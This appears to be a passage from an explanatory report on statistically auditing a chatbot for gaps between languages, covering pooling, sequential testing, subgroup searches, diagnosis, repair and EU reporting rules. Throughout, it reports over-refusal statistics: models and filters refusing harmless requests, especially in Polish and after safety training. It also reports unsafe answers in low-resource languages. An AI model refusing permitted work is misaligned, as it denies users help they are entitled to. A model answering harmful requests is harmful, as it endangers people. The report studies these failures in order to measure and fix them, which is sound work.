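### Pooling related languages and oversampling small ones

A language with 500 conversations gives a poor estimate alone, but related languages provide some evidence about it. A hierarchical model combines the two by estimating each language's rate together with how much related languages typically differ. In the simplest version, the estimate is

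$$w \times \text{own rate} + (1-w) \times \text{average of related languages}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the typical difference between a language and its relatives, and $s$ is the standard error of the language's own rate. Suppose the checker finds 20 refusals in 500 Yoruba conversations, a rate of 4%, while related languages average 2.5% and typically differ from that average by 0.5 percentage points. Then $s$ is about 0.9 points, $w$ is 0.25, and the pooled estimate is 2.9%. With 5,000 Yoruba conversations and the same 4% rate, the estimate would be 3.6%.

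Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that hierarchical models can make corrections like Bonferroni unnecessary. A correction leaves a freak result of 4% unchanged and widens its margin of error, while pooling moves the result towards the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply hierarchical models to AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

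Pooling data from related languages is reliable only to the extent that those languages behave alike. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in 63 languages and found that accuracy typically differed by 8 to 9 points between languages. Known features such as script, language family and distance from English explained 79% of the variation between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. This is good evidence for pooling accuracy data, although the percentages may be somewhat too high because a family with only one language in the data can fit that language perfectly. Nobody has shown that refusals or unsafe answers follow the same pattern.

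If Yoruba's true rate is 4%, the pooled estimate of 2.9% understates the problem for Yoruba speakers. A checker should therefore also publish the unpooled rate and treat a large difference between the two as a reason to collect more data.

Oversampling is the direct way to get more data. If Yoruba makes up 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten in Yoruba. Drawing 3,800 conversations from each language solves this if the logs go back far enough. A huge English sample can't make up for a small Yoruba one, because even if the checker knew the English rate exactly, they would still need about 2,300 Yoruba conversations for the comparison.

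Samples of equal size work well for comparing groups but poorly for measuring the chatbot's overall rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that they can overrepresent small categories and underrepresent those that hold most of the answers. If the rate is 3% in Yoruba and 2% in the other language, the plain average is 2.5%, but the overall rate is almost exactly 2% if hardly anyone writes in Yoruba. The checker has to weight each language by its real share of the answers before reporting an overall rate.

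### Checking a dashboard every day

Staff who monitor a live chatbot will probably check a dashboard each morning and raise an alarm when a gap between user groups becomes statistically significant, without waiting to collect a planned sample. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant gap, so the overall false alarm rate rises above the 5% set for a single test.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured how often repeated testing gives a false alarm in simulated surveys with no real effect. An ordinary test, repeated after every ten respondents from the hundredth to the 2,500th, gave at least one false alarm in about 35% of the simulations. The rate keeps rising with more data and, according to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), approaches 100% if the monitoring never stops.

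Sequential tests fix this by requiring stronger evidence, so that the risk stays at 5% however often anyone looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed p-values of this kind for websites that compare two versions of a page. One family of such tests works like a series of bets, and a simple version for the Yoruba example goes like this:

1. Start with an imaginary dollar, and put half in an account that always bets on Yoruba having more refusals and half in one that always bets on English.
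2. Each round, take one new conversation in each language, from users who haven't appeared before.
3. If the model refused both requests or neither, move on. If it refused exactly one, each account wins or loses 20% of its money.
4. Raise the alarm if the two accounts together ever reach $20.

If the two languages have the same refusal rate, a lone refusal is equally likely to be in either, so the bets are fair. Fair bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20, which keeps false alarms within the 5% limit. If the true refusal rates are 2% and 3%, the Yoruba account tends to grow. The alarm then comes after about 3,700 rounds on average, close to the size of a planned test, but one run in five takes more than about 5,200.

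*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops sequential tests for gaps between groups. These tests are somewhat less sensitive than ordinary ones, but they let a checker stop early if the gap is larger than expected. When *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary tests found 24 of 27 effects significant and the sequential test found 20.

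A provider may also want an alarm only for gaps above some tolerance, say one percentage point. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested this on simple yes-or-no classifiers. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict. In the extreme case, with both at 1.0 points, no realistic sample could show whether the gap exceeded the tolerance.

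### When the model or its users change

Months of monitoring usually cover more than one version of the model. If the old version had a gap and the new one doesn't, pooling the data can set off an alarm about a problem that no longer exists. Restarting the test with each version avoids this, but each test carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. With 12 versions a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 46%, so the provider has to divide the 5% among the versions.

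A developer can also test directly whether a new version of a model behaves differently. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) sent the same prompts to two versions and applied a betting test to the toxicity of the answers. They compared three small open models with versions whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3 8B, one of the three, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Running such a test separately in each language would show whether an update had changed the chatbot for Yoruba speakers only.

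Users also change. If medical questions rise from 10% of Yoruba conversations in June to 20% in July, the refusal rate goes up even though the model hasn't changed, just as different topics create a raw gap between two groups. Lenders face the same problem when their mix of loans shifts. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) presents a method for checking credit models that separates the effect of a changed mix from real deterioration. The method also separates out products that exist in only one period, because there is nothing to compare them with. Conversations that use a chatbot's new voice feature would need to be separated out for the same reason.

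As with two groups, the result depends on which mix of topics the checker uses, and it can change direction. Suppose a new version's refusal rate is 0.5 points lower on general questions and 3 points higher on medical ones. The overall rate then falls by 0.15 points with June's mix but rises by 0.2 points with July's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reversals aren't limited to small samples or contrived numbers. Here too, the remedy is to publish the change for each topic.

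### Searching for groups nobody named

The worst-served group may be one that nobody thought to test, such as older Yoruba speakers who ask about medication. Software can test every combination of language, age and topic, but the number of tests grows quickly. Fifty languages, six age bands and ten topics make 3,000 groups. Checking ten behaviours in each group takes 30,000 tests, which would produce about 1,500 false alarms at the 5% level.

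A combination of user attributes can also seem to have its own effect when it doesn't. Suppose the refusal rate is 2% for younger English speakers, and that writing in Yoruba and being over 60 each add one percentage point. Older users writing in Yoruba then have a rate of 4%, higher than the 3% for users with only one of these attributes, even though the combination itself adds nothing.

Many audits would report a bias against a combination of attributes even when the attributes' separate effects simply add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested that practice on 150 artificial data sets with only additive effects. The usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations. Their own test, which compares each combination with the sum of its attributes' separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. It was less reliable on answers rounded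 to a questionnaire scale, where it raised at least one false flag in 20% of the data sets, but the published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

A 4% refusal rate is equally bad for an older Yoruba speaker whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for the repair, because if there are two separate effects, each needs its own fix.

Rahul and colleagues then had 13 open models rate the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian characters. Their test flagged 3.0% of the combinations, while the usual criterion flagged 7.1%. The strongest of the flagged combinations involved gender identity and sexual orientation in every model, and the three main ones reappeared when the researchers tested five of the models on 5,000 new characters. However, the direction of the effects changed with the wording of the prompt, and the study measured how models judge people described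 to them, not how they treat users.

Retesting on new data is essential because a search picks out the luckiest and unluckiest groups. If 500 groups each have 500 conversations and a true refusal rate of 2%, the unluckiest group will probably show a rate of about 4%, which will most likely fall back to around 2% in a fresh sample.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) searched for the kinds of question that Claude Haiku 4.5 gets wrong. They looked for patterns in one part of the data and reported only those that held up in the rest. In simulations of one benchmark with no real patterns, this check cut the chance of a false report from 23.0% to 8.5%. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did better, at 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it.

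The samples of 115 to 160 questions were far too small to find moderate differences. A real difference of 15 percentage points passed both steps less than 10% of the time, so finding no pattern in two public benchmarks is very weak evidence that there was none.

With enough data, searching first and confirming afterwards also takes fewer conversations than correcting for every test. A Bonferroni correction for 30,000 tests would require about 15,400 independent conversations per group to distinguish a 2% rate from a 3% rate. If the search picks out five groups, confirming them takes about 5,700 fresh conversations per group. These have to come from different users, because someone the model often refused in the first sample will probably get refusals in the second too.

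## Confirming a difference and deciding whether it is a fault

Many alarms are due to chance, an unreliable judge or a difference in what people ask. Suppose a dashboard shows that a chatbot refuses 5% of harmless requests in Polish and 2% in English. Gaps like this can be real, and much larger. On the benchmark *IndicSafe* (2026), the old model Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. But the provider should run five checks on the alarm before changing anything.

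| Check | Polish | English | Gap | The inquiry ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The alarm itself) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 points | |
| Fresh sample | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.4 points | the gap is close to zero |
| Validated judge | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.7 points | the corrected rates match |
| Like-for-like tasks | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.3 points | no task has a gap |
| Paired test | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.2 points | the model refuses equally often in both languages |
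| Native-speaker reading | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.9 points | most of the extra refusals turn out to be justified |

The fresh sample comes from different users and the same version of the model, and the gap shrinks because chance had inflated the one that raised the alarm. With 3,800 users per language and one conversation each, a measured gap of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a provider that cares only about gaps of 1 point or more could stop investigating.

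Next, native speakers check the judge. In this example, the judge catches 95% of refusals in both languages, but it mislabels 1% of Polish answers as refusals, compared with 0.2% of English ones. Correcting for this leaves a gap of 1.7 points. If the judge had mislabelled 2.6% of the Polish answers, the corrected gap would be close to zero.

Comparing similar tasks in each language can show that an apparent language problem has another cause. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety filter and found that it wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of English ones. All the wrongly flagged Ukrainian texts were near-copies of harmful ones with a few words changed. Among harmless texts translated from English, including near-copies of this kind, the rate in Ukrainian was 0.8%. The type of text therefore explains the difference better than the language does. If the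 Polish alarm had a similar explanation, the provider could stop looking for a language problem, though it might still want to fix the refusals.

For the paired test, translators produce Polish and English versions of 2,000 harmless requests, and the model refuses 62 in Polish and 38 in English. If the counts were equal, the test would rule out the language itself as a cause of the difference seen in deployment, but not the way Polish users write, because translated requests don't reproduce it.

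Finally, native speakers check whether the requests are harmless. In a small study for *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety experts agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful requests but only 65% of the labels on harmless ones. The readers shouldn't know which requests the model refused, since a refusal can make an innocent question look suspicious. Here they remove six requests whose Polish versions ask for something dangerous, all of which the model had refused only in Polish. That leaves 56 Polish refusals and 38 English ones. If the model refused 30 requests only in Polish and 12 only in English, chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 1% of the time, so the gap is probably real.

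### Finding the part that causes the gap

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate safety filter, and the system prompt or a stored memory can make a refusal more likely. The provider can rerun the remaining 1,994 requests with one part removed at a time.

| Set-up | Polish | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
| Without stored memory | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
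| Without the system prompt | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
| Without the safety filter | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.1 points |

The system prompt causes some refusals in both languages, but the filter causes nearly all of the gap between them. Removing one part at a time can miss a cause when two parts, such as the filter and the model, would each refuse the same request, because removing either one leaves the refusal in place. The provider should therefore also run the model alone and record which part acted on each request.

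A safety filter could plausibly cause a difference in Polish. *Bielik Guard* (2026) tested safety filters on texts from real users and found that multilingual ones wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts. Over 92% of the texts flagged by one of them, Llama Guard 3 1B, were safe by that filter's own rules. Filters that rely on a list of words can instead flag too little. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, such a list wrongly flagged 52.7% of English test cases that were harmless but resembled hate speech. The list had few Arabic words, so in Arabic it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless cases and missed all of the implicit hate.

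Outsiders can't switch off a filter, but some products show when one has been triggered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes an Anthropic announcement that requests flagged by certain filters will visibly go to an older model, and that developers will receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a system prompt can change a model's responses. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with the claude.ai prompt. For Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. The share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely also rose, from 94.67% to 99.53%. These figures combine seven languages, so they can't show which users get the extra refusals. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the figures also leave out any refusals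 by its filters.

If the gap persists when the model runs alone, comparing the model with others can help show whether its training is the cause. *PowerBench* describes a study in which five models translated criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Only two refused often, and their refusal rates differed between the four languages. The researchers attributed this to how each model was trained, since a problem with the languages themselves would probably have affected all five.

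### How the route through a language changes advice

The effect of translation is harder to isolate, because translating a question changes the model's input and usually also the language of its answer. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, separated these effects. They took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, divided equally between work, friends, relationships and family, and machine-translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then answered them in several ways.

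In one test, the models had to choose between confrontation (raising the issue directly), disengagement (stepping back), and redirection (something like mediation or compromise). The table leaves out disengagement, which stayed between 13% and 16%.

| Route | Confrontation | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| Question translated and then translated back, English answer | 35.4% | 50.3% |
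| Question in the other language, English answer | 30.1% | 54.6% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| English question and answer, model told it is a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% |

Errors in translating the question don't explain why the models recommended confrontation less often in other languages, because translating a question and back slightly raised the rate. Most of the drop, from 35.4% to 30.1%, came from reading the question in another language. Answering in that language lowered the rate by only another 1.3 points. (This last comparison is a weak test, since the models had to name their choice in English on every route.)

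The models' written advice followed a different pattern. Won and Hu had GPT-4o rate how much attention the advice paid to feelings and relationships. The rating fell by 0.05 standard deviations when the models read the question in another language, and by a further 0.26 when they also answered in that language. But the models translated those answers back into English before GPT-4o rated them, and translation can make writing blander. Native speakers would have to rate the original answers to show whether translation caused the larger drop.

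The gap varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 38.4% of the time when the question had been translated into the other language and back, but only 19.3% of the time when it worked entirely in the other language. For one of the Gemma models, the figures were 26.1% and 25.5%. A checker therefore can't assume that a gap in one model exists in another.

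Telling a model that it is a native speaker of a language was a poor substitute for using that language. For example, when asked about a boyfriend who answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 chose redirection in Korean but confrontation when it played a Korean speaker in English. Across all languages, playing a native speaker also produced advice with fewer concrete steps. This result held when Won and Hu kept only the best translations, and a second judge agreed with most of it.

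The study doesn't show which advice is better. The questions may reflect Western assumptions, and nobody asked speakers of the 12 languages what they thought of the answers. Won and Hu warn against treating the results as evidence about real communities. Models recommend confrontation less often in Korean, and whether that is a fault depends on what we want from them.

### Three standards for calling a difference a fault

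Under **identical treatment**, any difference between answers to the same request is a fault. Under **equal quality of outcome**, answers may differ as long as users end up equally well informed and equally able to act. Under **fit with local norms**, an answer should suit the people who receive it, so giving everyone the same answer can be a fault.

The Polish refusals fail all three, since nobody benefits when a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question. Tone is harder to judge. The Decoder reported that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in English, and a model might also be less frank in Hindi when someone asks for criticism of a business plan.

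| Standard | Warmer tone | Less frank criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment | Fault | Fault |
| Equal quality of outcome | No fault if users are as well informed | Fault if users miss problems that English speakers hear about |
| Fit with local norms | No fault if Hindi speakers like it | No fault if Hindi speakers find blunt criticism rude |

The strongest argument for allowing such differences is that treating everyone identically usually means treating everyone like an English speaker. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with surveys from 16 societies. When asked in English, the models understated the differences between societies. Asking in the local language reduced this underestimate by 22–69%, depending on the model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate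 Statements* (2026) calls it potentially concerning when a model expresses the same values in English and Chinese.

Similar problems arise with facts. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a health benchmark that marked down dietary advice for women in India because the advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

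The strongest objection is that language is a poor guide to who the user is. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a patient in Buenos Aires. Switching to a local language can even erase differences between countries in a model's answers. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. A bilingual person is also the same user after switching from English to Hindi. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) argues that a model's stance on cultural questions shouldn't change with the language if the user is the same.

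Appeals to culture can also excuse bad service. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe, and gave more stigmatising answers, in Chinese than in English. If a model underestimates depression in Chinese, that is a fault, even if the difference is described as cultural.

Experts don't agree on a standard for deciding whether a difference is a fault. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to the culture associated with each language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred the same answer, while 57% in the United States preferred adaptation. The question forced a choice between two extremes and didn't separate medical content from how it is delivered,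 so many respondents may have held a position in between. Bui and colleagues found no study of which approach serves patients better.

Equal quality of outcome is the most useful of the three standards for a checker, because it separates manner from substance. A warmer tone is acceptable if the facts and warnings are the same. Advice that depends on local law or medicine should follow the country the user mentions, and the model can ask if the user hasn't named one.

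Evaluators can test whether a model is equally frank in Hindi and English by measuring what readers learn from its criticism. They can show Hindi and English speakers the model's comments, in their own language, on plans with five known flaws, and ask them to list what they would fix. If both groups find four flaws on average, the Hindi comments are just more polite. If the Hindi speakers find only two, the difference is a fault, even if they enjoyed the comments more.

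### Repairing the fault and testing again

The right repair depends on the cause. For the Polish chatbot, the quickest repair is to make the filter less sensitive in Polish, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. Another option is a filter built for Polish. *Bielik Guard* presents one and reports few false alarms. The share of harmful texts it misses is unknown, because people labelled only texts that at least one filter had flagged.

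When the model itself is at fault, the usual remedy is more safety training in more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested this on small open models. It first trained them on refusals of harmful requests and answers to similar harmless ones, then on pairs of better and worse answers that the models had written themselves. The table shows rates before training and after each stage, averaged over many languages.

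| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in all three models, and the researchers report almost as much improvement in languages left out of the training as in the others. The first stage replaced many of the unsafe answers with needless refusals. The second stage largely reversed this for Apertus and Llama, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before.

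Some of Olmo's new refusals may be justified, since the experts disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels. The result for Llama also depends on the test. On a separate benchmark of harmless requests, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Training also lowered Llama's score on a set of maths problems from 84.0% to 68.5%. The researchers suspect that their general training data and aggressive first stage are partly responsible, so a company with better data might lose less.

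Safety training only in languages with plenty of text may not make a model safe in other languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Qwen3 8B still gave unsafe answers to 23.39% of the requests in a multilingual benchmark after such training. The paper's method focuses training on the parts of the network that handle safety across languages, and it kept refusals of harmless requests close to their original level. This fits a finding in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally in low-resource languages but often fail to refuse the harmful ones. Strengthening the internal signal for harm made the models refuse them again.

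After any repair, the provider should repeat the paired test with new requests, because engineers may have tuned the fix to the old ones. The new set needs harmful requests as well as harmless ones, or a filter that blocks nothing in Polish would pass. It should also include other languages, because if one filter serves them all, adjusting it for Polish may change how it treats Czech.

### What providers must monitor and report

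In the EU, the strictest duties cover high-risk systems. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on these systems throughout their lifetime, according to the compliance site Standard Intelligence. Article 73 requires reports to the authorities on serious incidents and widespread infringements, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination can qualify.

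Most of these duties haven't started. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system in any case.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and HaystackID reports that the amendments left them unchanged. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. The code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

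act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what a report on one of these models must contain. It includes any failures of the safeguards and any patterns from monitoring after release that could be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. If the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to report it.

These duties are not aimed at gaps between languages, but they can make a provider's records of such gaps important. If someone used a chatbot in Yoruba to plan an attack on a power grid, logs showing that it often answered harmful requests in Yoruba would belong in the report. A higher refusal rate for harmless requests in Polish would not normally require a report, so Polish speakers depend on the provider choosing to look for the problem.
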